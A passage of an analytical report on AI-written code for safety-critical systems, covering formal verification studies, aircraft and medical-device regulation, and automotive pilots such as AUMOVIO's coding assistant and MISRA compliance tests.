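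A few weeks later, Google DeepMind went further towards full security guarantees. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents proved properties such as the secrecy of past messages for the code behind the messaging app Signal. Nobody needs to read the proof, which runs to about 6.5 million lines, but people do have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description it rests on. That is only one line in 250, but it is still enough to fill a thick book, and an error in it could make the whole proof worthless.

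### Proofs of the wrong thing

A proof shows only that code meets its specification. The Dafny example above is correct but incomplete because its specification omits the requirement that the sensors disagree for a full second. It also treats readings as whole numbers of unlimited size, but a real processor's integers have a limited range.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and the choice of assumptions. They work for a verification firm that sells this expertise, but the measurements support their argument.

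*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how verification can go wrong. A program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result isn't negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0, and the proof still succeeds.

They then measured how often specifications are missing by repeating an earlier method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had checked things like whether the program finishes, not whether its answer is right. Only 1.9% had a guarantee tied to a separately defined specification. The prompt, copied from the earlier method, didn't require more, so this result is a reason to distrust the 99.1% figure rather than the model.

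Their own system does require a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 14.8% of 1,545 failed on another. Errors in the code translation or the tests could explain some of these failures, but weak specifications seem the most likely cause. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the specifications and the programs, so a misreading could carry over from one to the other, just as it can from code to tests.

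Specifications can also be too narrow. In one *VERINA* example, a task takes a number k that can be as large as the number of distinct elements in a list, but the model's specification required k to be smaller than that number. A proof that code meets this specification would be valid but wouldn't cover the case where the two are equal.

In safety-critical work, a human engineer would normally write or approve the specification, so the code and the specification would no longer share an author. DeepMind's provers worked this way, against an approved specification. This also shifts the engineer's work back to the requirements, where errors in flight software usually arise.

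### What the checks did in FORGE

FORGE is a working example of the whole arrangement. Wei and colleagues chose ordinary Java because models have been trained on far more of it than of Dafny. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the Java in a restricted style. Conventional programs then extract a model of the controller's behaviour from the code and translate it for three verifiers. Dafny checks each change of operating mode against its conditions. FDR4 searches the whole controller for states in which it gets stuck or loops forever. Isabelle, a theorem prover, checks rules that must hold in every state. When a check fails, the system turns the error into an instruction to fix specific lines of Java, and Claude tries again.

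The researchers tried this on three published designs: a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The designs had 23, 51 and 81 requirements, and the finished controllers were 221 to 618 lines long.

| Condition | Runs | Runs that ended fully verified |
|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 30 | 0 |
| Feedback from compiling and translating, but not from the verifiers | 15 | 0 |
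| Full feedback | 15 | 15, after two or three rounds |

The middle row matters most because it shows that the improvement came from the verifiers' feedback, not merely from a second attempt. The verifiers also caught different faults. Among the stopping points without verifier feedback, only Isabelle found a fault at two, and only Dafny did at six.

The score of zero out of 30 makes the first drafts look worse than they were. Every draft for the ground robot clashed with a reserved word, `clock`, and every draft for the chemical robot failed to compile, which any firm would notice immediately. The final score of 15 out of 15 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the system derives its Dafny conditions from the Java that the model wrote. If the model misread a safe distance, the condition would probably contain the same error and the proof would succeed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge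 that their requirement links catch missing code but not incorrect code. They also haven't qualified the translation programs, and they present the output as evidence for an engineer to review.

One of the fixes also produced a small derived requirement. Isabelle reported that the chemical robot's final mode had no next step, so the system prompted the model to add an idle step there. The change is harmless, but in an aircraft project somebody would probably have to record it.

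### What outsiders can infer from checked code

Someone who saw only FORGE's finished controllers would see a perfect record, and it would look much the same if the model had needed ten rounds instead of two. As with the two pump makers, success behind strong checks is good evidence about the checks but only weak evidence about the model. It also suggests that checking and repair cost less than writing the code by hand, but each round takes only a few minutes of computing, so that could be true even with many failed drafts.

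If a supplier keeps its checks fixed and the share of rejected drafts falls from one model to the next, it has evidence that the models have improved. Kleppmann writes that he would rather have AI-generated code with a proof than handcrafted code. A firm that agreed with him could reasonably adopt a model whose drafts failed nine times out of ten, as long as the specification was right and generating ten drafts cost little.

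## Use and trials in aircraft and medical devices

No aircraft or medical device maker appears to have published how often its checks reject AI-written drafts, which would give outsiders direct evidence about the tools. Makers have announced using AI for documents, engineering analysis and test scripts, nearly always with a person reviewing the output, but they seldom publish measurements. They also rarely give an integrity level, because most of these announcements don't concern software that will fly or treat patients.

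### Aircraft makers start with documents

Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026. An Airbus AI specialist has since said that the first applications should be in documentation and pilot assistance (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*, 2026). Documentation could mean anything from maintenance manuals to certification records. Neither application involves writing flight code, so the agreement is little evidence of whether Airbus would trust AI to write it. Airbus doesn't appear to have published any results.

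Beyond Aero, a French start-up with 80 engineers, is developing a six-seat business aircraft with hydrogen fuel cells, which it hopes to bring into service in the early 2030s. In November 2026 it unveiled AeroAI, a system of AI agents that traces the effects of design changes and drafts analyses and certification documents. Co-founder Valentin Chomel told Corporate Jet Investor, in *Beyond Aero using agentic AI to speed aircraft development* (2026), that the system never validates or releases anything by itself. A named engineer reviews, approves and signs every output.

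Beyond Aero claims that AeroAI cuts engineer-hours per page of certification documents by more than 200%, which is impossible because a 100% cut would leave no hours. If the company means that engineers now produce three times as many pages per hour, hours per page have fallen by about two thirds. Hours per page is a weak measure, because a tool can lower it just by writing longer documents.

Chomel was unusually open about errors. He said that parts of AeroAI are deterministic, including the one that finds information relevant to certification requirements, but that the part that explores designs can make mistakes. In his example, one bad reference point in a complex schematic flips the sign of a Z coordinate, which might place a component below a reference plane instead of above it. Reviewers can look for errors like this, but the company hasn't said how often they occur or what share its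 engineers catch, so outsiders can't estimate p or c.

AeroAI also includes a set of agents called Sentinel, which checks every change to the aircraft's 3D model, requirements or test results against the company's engineering data and the aircraft's EASA certification requirements. Sentinel is meant to map everything the change affects and propose actions in under 24 hours. Chomel compared this with an industry average of 17 days for a medium-sized change. The 24 hours is a design target, not a measurement, and the 17 days may include work that Sentinel leaves to engineers.

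An engineer reviewing such a map can easily see that an item doesn't belong, but noticing that one is missing means working out the effects of the change independently, which is the work Sentinel is supposed to save. If engineers used the map to decide which tests not to repeat, Sentinel would be replacing a check and would probably need qualification.

JetZero, a US company developing an aircraft whose wing and fuselage merge into one shape, uses AI agents even earlier in the design process. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026) reprints an account of a demonstration with the design-software company nTop and the chipmaker Nvidia. Agents filled in design parameters, sent the geometry to cloud computers and passed the results to aerodynamic analysis tools overnight, so that an engineer can compare dozens of shapes in the morning. The agents didn't write any flight software,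 and mistakes at this stage mostly waste time because detailed design and certification come later.

A few smaller projects come closer to software certification. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) presents work by the German company Astra Labs on using language models for process assurance, or checking that a software team followed its approved process. The certification tool among the finalists in EASA's AI competition is called Xcert AI, according to Ryan. EASA chose the ten finalists from 50 submissions. Neither developer appears to have published a measured result.

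### Code in certified aircraft

No aircraft or avionics maker appears to have said publicly that AI wrote code in its certified airborne software, at any level from A to E. The approval process wouldn't make this public either. DO-178C requires a supplier to record the tools in its development environment, which should include any coding agent, but the supplier shares its certification records with the authority and its customer, not the public. The public data sheet for an approved aircraft type covers details such as engines, weights and speed limits. If an engineer pastes a function from a chatbot into her editor, even the supplier's own records might not show it.

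Researchers have run small trials on problems that resemble flight software. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4.0 on problems from a Lockheed Martin benchmark, including a monitor that compares three redundant signals and stops an error in one of them from spreading. The models received a requirement in plain English and the C code meant to meet it, and had to turn the requirement into assertions, which are statements in the code that must always be true. The researchers then ran ESBMC, a conventional checker, to look for inputs that break an assertion.

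As with machine-checked proofs, a conventional program does the final check, and an engineer can read a one-line assertion much faster than a page of code. However, the models' input included the code as well as the requirement. Dong Huang and colleagues found that models write weaker tests when given faulty code, and the same could happen with assertions. For example, if the code ignores a faulty signal for too long, the model might write an assertion that allows the delay.

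The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a firm's own computer, but excluded it from the results because it failed every task. Local models matter to avionics suppliers, who may not be able to send their code to an outside company. Much stronger open-weight models are available now, so this failure is weak evidence of what a supplier could run in late 2026.

*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) checks C++ code from five chatbots against MISRA C++, a set of rules that forbid risky ways of using the language. DO-178C requires a supplier to define coding standards and follow them, so rule violations would have to be found and fixed. But conventional static analysers find most such violations automatically, so frequent violations are mainly a nuisance. Code that follows every rule could still contain logic errors.

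### What US authorities advise

The FAA doesn't forbid AI-written code. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA says that its existing rules weren't written with AI in mind but are general enough to cover it. Companies are responsible for their products and for showing that those products comply, "regardless of how those artifacts are created". An avionics supplier therefore remains responsible for a faulty function written by a model, just as it would for one written by a contractor.

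The roadmap mainly concerns AI running inside aircraft, but the FAA also ranks ways of using AI to improve safety work. It puts finding warning signs of accidents in operating data first, and software development, software testing and requirements traceability second. The FAA thinks that language models might eventually do this second group of tasks with more assurance than manual work provides. It notes that models can make things up or fail to meet some criteria, but also that existing aviation systems are vulnerable to human error in the same activities. Comparing models with fallible people is fair, and more favourable to AI than the comparisons its critics often make.

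The FAA describes using AI for safety as a high-priority research topic, not something suppliers should already rely on. It expected this research to demonstrate feasibility in three to six years, roughly 2027 to 2030. One project that was already under way uses AI to generate test data for each requirement. In the longer term, the FAA imagines a model that processes all the material on an aircraft and identifies gaps in the safety reports, because no single person can remember every aspect of a modern aircraft's design.

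In May 2026, NASA (2026) promoted its software engineering handbook as a resource that teams can use with generative AI for analysis and planning. NASA's list of handbook topics includes one on AI and software engineering and another on automatically generated code. But in its guidance on software assurance for AI, NASA recommends that projects limit AI to applications that aren't safety-critical unless, among other things, they have a documented AI safety case (a structured argument that the use is safe).

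That guidance is about AI that becomes part of NASA's systems and helps make decisions. It doesn't clearly cover a coding agent that writes ordinary code. If it did, a team might need a safety case before letting an agent write a spacecraft's flight software; otherwise, the usual software standards would apply. The recommendation holds only until NASA's policy changes.

The US Department of Defense (DoD) playbook *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, which is undated, recommends AI for test scaffolding, repetitive code, documentation and the scripts that set up cloud infrastructure. These tasks follow familiar patterns and are easy to review. The playbook advises developers to always review the output, as they would a junior colleague's changes. The DoD considers fully autonomous coding agents not yet ready for mission-critical use.

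Parts of this playbook are out of date. The DoD supports its caution by noting that some leading AI companies restrict their own engineers from using AI for production code, but by 2026 AI companies were using their models to write most of their code. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) said that AI had "a ways to go" in refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), but models have improved a great deal since then. The advice to review everything has held up better because it doesn't depend on how good the models were at the time.

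### AI inside the aircraft is a different approval problem

News reports that regulators are "certifying AI" in aircraft almost always concern neural networks that run during a flight. The US example furthest along seems to be a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a level D function, which the pilot can ignore, so that it and the FAA could work out at low risk what evidence a neural network needs for certification.

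*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how Collins sent the FAA a paper covering the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and how the two then agreed on a method for showing compliance. Cofer works for Collins. EASA is stricter and will at first accept only applications in which no machine-learning component is at level A or B. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, by Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), works through the safety arguments for a neural network that would use three cameras to help keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. The FAA sponsored the work, but the system is hypothetical and the report isn't FAA policy.

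A new standard should eventually cover such components. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, has been working on AI in aviation since 2019. Its main document is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and it doesn't appear to have come out since. EUROCAE planned three supporting reports, including one on use cases, for June 2027.

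The delay in publishing ED-324 can't explain why suppliers haven't announced AI-written code. ED-324 is about systems that contain machine learning, and DO-178C already covers ordinary code, so publication would make little difference to a supplier that wants a language model to write such code.

A maker that puts a neural network in the cockpit must also tell the regulator, because it needs a new method of compliance. It doesn't have to disclose code from a language model if engineers check the code fully. This is why the public knows quite a lot about one altitude advisory at level D but not whether AI wrote any of the conventional software around it.

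### What an FDA clearance reveals about the code

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. In a typical letter, sent to Shenzhen TPH Technology in May, the FDA (2026) found a wearable breast pump substantially equivalent to earlier devices for its stated use. That finding is not a judgment of how the company wrote the software.

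The FDA's 2023 guidance on device software asks manufacturers to describe what the software does, analyse its hazards, list its requirements, show its architecture and report test results. They should also list known unfixed bugs and summarise their development process. If a failure could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury, as with an infusion pump, the FDA asks for more documentation, including the detailed design and the results of lower-level tests.

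For the pump's dose check, FDA reviewers would therefore see the hazard of a mistyped rate, the requirement that prevents it, the design, and a test showing that the motor stays off at 10.1 ml/h. They normally wouldn't see the line of code. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) goes further and says the FDA never sees the code. Innolitics is a US firm that builds medical software and helps clients through clearance, so it knows the process well, but it also earns money from the approach it recommends.

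FDA clearance depends little on how a maker writes the code. In December 2025, for example, the FDA cleared version 2.0 of AccurECG, an electrocardiogram analysis system. The maker had rewritten the software in Python, while the earlier device it used for comparison was written in LabVIEW, a graphical programming language. The FDA can accept a complete change of code if the new version does the same job and the evidence supports it. The finding would be the same if AI had done the rewriting.

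The FDA publishes a summary of most 510(k) submissions, and Innolitics found several that describe development methods. PathAI, for example, mentions Scrum, a way of organising work in short cycles, in the summary for its AISight software. Innolitics expects that many more firms use such methods without saying so. No maker of a cleared device appears to have stated in a public summary that AI wrote the device's code, but makers have no duty to disclose this and little reason to volunteer it.

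Innolitics counted a record 390 clearances of stand-alone medical software in 2025, and 59% of those products included AI. Nobody has a comparable count of products containing AI-written code. The number is unlikely to be zero, since professionals in Sonar's survey estimated that AI wrote or helped write 42% of their code that year. Medical software firms are probably more cautious than the average respondent, but even if only one product in 20 contained AI-written code, that would be about 20 products from 2025 alone.

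### Wrapping a prototype in verified engineering

Innolitics argues that medical firms can get "vibe-coded" software cleared, contrary to a common view among regulatory consultants. Vibe coding means describing what one wants to a model and accepting the code with little or no editing. Innolitics says that no code inherently complies with IEC 62304, whether a model or a person wrote it, because compliance depends on the evidence about the code. A firm can therefore keep its prototype and add the evidence afterwards.

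The worked example is hypothetical. Some cardiologists use a language model to write a Python program that detects early heart failure from the readings of a wearable heart monitor. It works well on their test data but has no error handling or documentation, and it relies on libraries that nobody has checked. Innolitics would proceed in five steps:

1. Treat the program as a black box and write down what goes in, what must come out, and how accurate it has to be.
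2. Analyse the hazards, such as corrupted data or a false alarm, and decide what will control each one.
3. Build a wrapper that rejects bad input, catches crashes and blocks results outside the expected range.
4. List every outside library, look for known security flaws and replace unsafe ones.
5. Test the wrapper and the program together, and link each requirement to a risk control and a passing test.

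Innolitics describes the prototype as a way to convey design intent and not as the finished device, but at the end of its example the core logic is still the model's original Python. This matters because the wrapper catches only some kinds of mistakes. Suppose the wearable takes 250 readings a second but the model's code assumes 500. The program will then calculate every gap between heartbeats as half its real length, so a resting heart rate of 70 beats a minute becomes 140. The wrapper lets this through because a person can have a heart rate of 140. Only the first or last step could catch the error, and only if somebody specified the sampling rate or tested with recordings from the actual wearable.

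The argument is strongest for products like this one, whose accuracy makers can measure. If the program misses none of 300 patients with early heart failure, its makers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of similar patients. They can make that claim without knowing who wrote the code, and that accuracy might be good enough for a tool that helps a cardiologist. The argument is much weaker for the infusion pump. A dose check that fails once in 100 uses would be a disaster, and a test on ordinary patients would probably not include the rare inputs on which it fails. IEC 62304 also requires a detailed design for each unit of class C software, so a pump maker couldn't rely only on testing what its code does.

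Innolitics also says it uses coding agents in its own work on FDA-regulated software, one of the few statements from a firm that AI writes code for medical products. It describes six practices but names no device, safety class or defect rate. Its engineers treat the written specification as the source of truth, partly because an agent forgets the codebase at the end of every session. They also use the specification to set hard limits on the length and complexity of functions, so that an agent can't return 1,000 lines for a problem that needs one. Smaller changes are easier to review, and Innolitics treats the review as a formal acceptance step. The practices are sensible, but Innolitics sells such services and gives no results to show that the practices work.

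### Test scripts and safety files for devices

*Reducing Barriers to Test Automation Through AI-Assisted Development* describes a more modest use that has been tried, automating tests that a medical device maker has to repeat for each software release. Many of these tests are tedious. A tester launches the application, changes some settings, clicks through a fixed sequence and saves the output. Developers used AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, to write scripts that do this automatically, for example in PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows.

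The developers reported that the tools reduced the effort of prototyping, debugging and documenting the scripts, and let them try ideas they would otherwise have put off. They did not report hours, error counts, a comparison group or the safety class of the software under test. A developer reviewed and validated every script. The reduced effort is plausible, but developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speed, so an impression of less effort is weak evidence.

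A test script can't put a fault into the device, but it can cause developers to miss one. Suppose a script tries a rate above the pump's limit and records a pass if no error window appears within five seconds. If the application freezes, the script still records a pass, though a human tester would notice the frozen screen. Developers can guard against this by running each script on a deliberately broken version of the software and confirming that the script reports a failure. This check takes little effort and works however the script was written.

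Language models are also starting to be used for devices' safety documents. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes a framework for using them that ties their output to evidence, and cites earlier work on AI-assisted risk management, including a feasibility study in radiotherapy. Although the output is only text, it can affect a device's safety because a risk file determines which hazards the engineers design against. If a model's draft of the infusion pump's hazard list leaves out the button for extra doses, and the reviewers don't notice, later tests won't reveal the gap. An error in a draft of the dose check would go through many more checks than an error in the hazard list.

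### The FDA's paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that contain generative AI, and took comments until 19 October. The FDA outlines a way to rate each device's risk on two axes, and suggests assessing its competence before it reaches patients, loosely as medical schools and hospitals train and evaluate doctors. The maker would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. The paper also covers monitoring after release and devices built on general-purpose models or AI agents.

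The paper's subject would include a chatbot that advises patients about their insulin, but not an infusion pump whose conventional code was written by a coding agent, because no AI would be running in the pump. The FDA's announcement doesn't mention AI that writes device software. If the paper leads to new rules, a pump maker's choice of coding tools would probably remain under the ordinary requirements for verifying software.

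The FDA has already cleared a product of the first kind. In June 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for what it calls the first software medical device with a language model that talks to patients, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The clearance letter is dated 23 December 2025, so the company waited about six months to announce it, even though it could advertise the device as a first. News about AI-written code is much less marketable and will probably take longer to reach outsiders.

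### How far the public record goes

The table ranks the disclosed uses by how directly they bear on AI writing critical code, with the least relevant first.

| Use | Case | Integrity level | Checks kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and analysis | Airbus and Mistral | None given | Not described | None published |
| Documents and analysis | Beyond Aero's AeroAI | None given | A named engineer signs every output | Company's own figures |
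| Tests | Scripts for medical device testing | None given | A developer reviews every script | Less effort, no figures |
| Product code | Innolitics's work with coding agents | None given | Written specification, size limits, formal review | None published; a seller's account |
| Product code | Innolitics's heart-failure example | None given | Wrapper, hazard analysis, tests | Hypothetical |
| High-integrity code | No disclosed case in aircraft or devices | – | – | – |

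The product-code rows are hard to interpret without integrity levels. Innolitics's agents might be writing a viewer for medical images or the code that controls a ventilator. The DoD's list of suitable tasks and the FAA's advice to use AI inside aircraft for less critical functions first both suggest that low-risk code will come first, but neither organisation has published how much AI-written code is already in use.

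How much an outsider can infer from the empty last row depends on how likely a supplier's use of AI would be to become public. Suppose ten avionics suppliers were quietly using AI to write high-integrity code, and each had a 10% chance of becoming publicly known. There would still be a 35% chance of hearing about none of them. Someone who began with even odds between this situation and no use at all would, after hearing of none, lower the chance of quiet use to about 26%. If each supplier had a 30% chance of becoming known, because AI companies like to advertise impressive customers, the chance of quiet use would fall to about 3%.

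Suppliers seem less likely to disclose their use of AI when engineers check all of the resulting code. They need no special approval for this use, gain little from telling airlines or patients about it, and might worry about how a court would treat the admission after an accident.

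## Use and trials in road vehicles

Carmakers have been more open about AI-written code than aircraft and device makers. In April 2026, General Motors chief executive Mary Barra said that AI generates nearly 90% of the code written by the company's autonomy team, according to a transcript of the *General Motors Co ($GM) Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The team is building a system that will steer and brake while the driver looks away from the road. Her statement seems to be the closest any large manufacturer has come to saying that AI writes its high-integrity code. But she didn't give an integrity level or say who reviews the code, and vehicle code is harder for AI than most of the software that AI companies write for themselves.

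### What sets vehicle code apart

A hypothetical anti-lock braking function shows most of the differences. It halves the brake pressure when a wheel slips too much, meaning the wheel turns much more slowly than the car is moving.

```
void LimitPressure(const Wheel_t *wheel, Brake_t *brake)
{
    if (wheel->slip > MAX_SLIP) {
        brake->pressure = brake->pressure / 2U;
    }
}
```

The language is C, which lets a program read or overwrite almost any part of memory by mistake. Most firms therefore follow MISRA C, the C counterpart of the MISRA C++ rules. Each rule is mandatory, required unless the firm documents a reason to depart from it, or advisory.

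Many cars also use AUTOSAR, a shared architecture that divides software into layers. The braking function should get the slip from a lower layer instead of reading the wheel sensor itself. A model might write code that reads the sensor directly, which could work on the test bench but be wrong for the car. The function may have to run every few milliseconds on a small chip, so extra instructions use time and memory that the chip may not have. `Wheel_t` and `MAX_SLIP` would also come from the supplier's private files, which AI companies rarely have in their training data. McKinsey's *From engines to algorithms* similarly lists computing limits, response time, hardware interfaces and certification as reasons firms find AI harder to apply to embedded software, which runs inside a device.

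*RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,142 embedded programming tasks from cars and other systems. Showing a model the surrounding code helped more consistently than any other kind of context. The study also tested models on state machines, which are diagrams of a system's modes and the events that switch between them, such as cruise control going from active to standby when the driver brakes. Models were reasonably good at drawing these diagrams but clearly worse at turning them into working code. Ten of the 12 developers interviewed for the study called state machines a core part of their work. Carmakers have little need for a language model to turn diagrams into code, because rule-based generators have done this for vehicles since the 1990s.

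### The AUMOVIO pilot

The most detailed account of AI coding at a car supplier is the October 2026 study *Generation and Verification*, by Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO. AUMOVIO, whose products include brake systems, was Continental's automotive business until 2025. The two companies built an assistant that plugs into coding agents such as Cline and Claude Code. Of its three tools, one generates a function, one edits existing code, and one, called `verify`, checks code against a set of rules.

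Most coding agents decide when to check their own work. Here developers can also run `verify` on any code, because the model that wrote a function is a poor judge of whether it needs scrutiny. Safety standards call for independent reviewers for the same reason.

To prepare the models, the researchers collected more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code. They paired each one with the requirements it had to meet, diagrams of its intended behaviour and the interfaces it could use. They set aside 822 functions for testing, 574 in C and 248 in C++. They gave some models all the information in the prompt, and also further trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on AUMOVIO's code.

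Nine developers volunteered to use the assistant on their own production tasks for two weeks. They rated the experience 3.89 out of 5 and the productivity gain 4.67 out of 7. Four used it daily and four rarely. Six of the eight who answered preferred the models that relied on prompts alone, probably because the hosted ones replied in 15 to 29 seconds, while the further-trained models took around 90 seconds. `verify` received four mentions as the most-used tool, and the other two tools received three each.

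Six of the nine developers said the code followed the rules always or most of the time, but only one chose "always". These figures all come from a survey, and the researchers didn't record how often developers ran the tools, whether any generated code entered the product, or how much the developers changed it first. The pilot therefore shows that some engineers at a brake supplier found the assistant useful, but it gives no estimate of p, the chance that a change contains a serious defect.

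### Why the models outscored the engineers

The researchers also compared the models' versions of the 822 functions with AUMOVIO's own shipped code. The table shows the average number of rule violations per function.

| Author | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, further trained | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
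| Qwen3-32B, further trained without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt only | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompt only | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Every model's C code scored higher than the engineers' code already in vehicles. The researchers attribute this to how their checkers score code, not to the models writing better code. The checkers search the text of each function for certain patterns, such as a test that a pointer isn't null before the function uses it.

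The braking function above has no such test. Its author may know that the calling function has already checked both addresses. A model that sees only this function would probably add its own:

```
    if ((wheel != NULL) && (brake != NULL)) {
```

The checker reports a violation in the engineer's version but not in the model's, although both behave identically in the car. The model's version is slightly slower and longer, and it gives engineers another branch to test. It could also hide a bug elsewhere in the code. If that bug passed the function an empty address, the function would leave the pressure unchanged and report no error.

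In C++ the engineers had the fewest coding violations by a clear margin. The researchers explain that the C++ rules depend more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, which the engineers follow routinely, so adding checks everywhere earns less credit. The architecture scores in C++ were all too low to show reliably whose code was better designed.

Another advantage for the models was that their prompts contained the rules the checkers used for scoring, whereas the engineers had written their code before the assistant existed. The comparison also set the models' first drafts against code that had been through AUMOVIO's reviews, which in the terms used for the two pump makers means comparing the models' p with the engineers' p(1 − c). That should have favoured the engineers, so a large win for the drafts is a reason to doubt the measure.

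The same doubt applies to any claim that AI code is as good as human code because it scores as well or better on automatic checkers. A model can learn, or read in its prompt, what a checker looks for. The study didn't test whether the generated functions compiled or met their requirements. A fairer comparison would run the same requirement-based tests on both versions and have reviewers count the serious defects in each without knowing which was AI-generated. AUMOVIO presumably already has tests for its shipped functions, so this might not take much extra work.

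Even without such an advantage, the result can depend on the checker. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared 8,918 C++ programs written for programming competitions by people and by three open-weight models. Static analysis rated the two groups about equally safe. When the researchers ran the programs with tools that detect errors such as reading outside the allotted memory, the models' code was about twice as likely to contain a confirmed error. Among the programs that the checker ESBMC could decide, it flagged the human code more often. The models were fairly weak and competition code has little in common with brake software, but a company making such a comparison could report only the result it preferred.

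### MISRA violations in AI-written C

AUMOVIO's checkers only approximate parts of the industry's standards, but two small studies used PC-lint Plus, a commercial analyser that checks actual MISRA rules. In 2025, *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* found that violations of MISRA C++ ranged from 13 in DeepSeek's code to 67 in Meta AI's. Each chatbot fixed a violation when the researcher pointed it out.

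Öztop (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, tested newer models for compliance with MISRA C, using code they generated in December 2025. Six tools each wrote two short programs three times, and every prompt demanded full compliance. On the easier program, a common checksum, the tools' averages ranged from 0.3 to 2.3 violations. The harder program encodes a message so that it contains no zero bytes, which lets a zero mark where the message ends.

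| Tool | Violations per file, harder program | Files that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 3 of 3, one after a correction |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

Claude produced the cleanest code, but its code also failed most often. Öztop suggests that Claude may have concentrated on the coding rules at the expense of the logic, but three files per tool are far too few to establish that. Both of Claude's failures involved extra zeros in the output, and some of these may have been the end marker. The prompt specified zero as the delimiter but not whether the encoder should add it, which a person could also have misread.

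About half of the 132 violations on the harder program broke a single advisory rule, that a function should have only one exit. The models often returned early when they detected an error, as a lot of public C code does, and a firm can decide not to follow an advisory rule. No file broke a mandatory rule. The most worrying violations were three cases of pointer arithmetic that could produce an invalid memory address. They were in decoders that ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot had added without being prompted to. A safety-critical project would have to remove these decoders or write requirements for them.

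A count of MISRA violations is a poor guide to how dangerous the code is. It mainly shows how many rounds of repair a coding agent would need. All of these models now have stronger successors.

### Sorting engineering tasks by risk

Carmakers could use language models for more than writing C functions. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), presented at the SAE World Congress in Detroit in April, analyses uses across the whole development of safety-critical systems. It classifies each use by how much the model does by itself, how much harm its errors could do, and how observable its output is. It also compares the safeguards for each use with those that engineers already apply to conventional automation.

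The brake function has high impact but is easy to observe, because engineers can read it, test it and perhaps prove it correct. If a model summarises 2,000 pages of test results and leaves out one failed braking test, the impact could be just as high, but nobody can see the omission without going back to the 2,000 pages. By this classification, a carmaker might reasonably let a model write brake code before it lets one summarise brake tests.

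Thomas and Wagner conclude that language models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of risk without suitable safeguards. Their paper is an analysis, so it doesn't measure how often the models help or cause harm. They also examine the psychology of trust, and warn against both relying on the tools too much and rejecting them without good reason. Both errors make adoption weaker evidence of reliability.

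### Which vehicle functions AI has reached

Companies' own accounts range from infotainment to automated driving.

| Company | Reported use of AI | Part of the vehicle | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Generates nearly 90% of the autonomy team's code | Automated driving, including steering and braking | Integrity level, review, share that runs in the car |
| AUMOVIO | Writes, edits and checks C and C++ in a pilot | Active production projects | Whether any of the code shipped |
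| Volvo Cars | Software work with Accenture and Google Cloud | Infotainment | How much of the saving came from AI |
| Volkswagen, Stellantis, Renault, Mercedes-Benz | Agents to shorten development | Not specified | Whether the agents write vehicle code |

Leggett (2026) reported in October, in *Software gains cut Volvo Cars infotainment dev feature costs by 40%*, that the cost of developing infotainment features at Volvo Cars fell by 40%. The claim comes from companies that sell such projects, and better cloud tools or a reorganised team could also cut costs. Autonews' *Европейские концерны подключили ИИ в борьбе с китайским автопромом*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, says the four European groups are introducing AI agents and other digital tools to get cars to market faster. They could be using these tools for anything from planning to parts purchasing.

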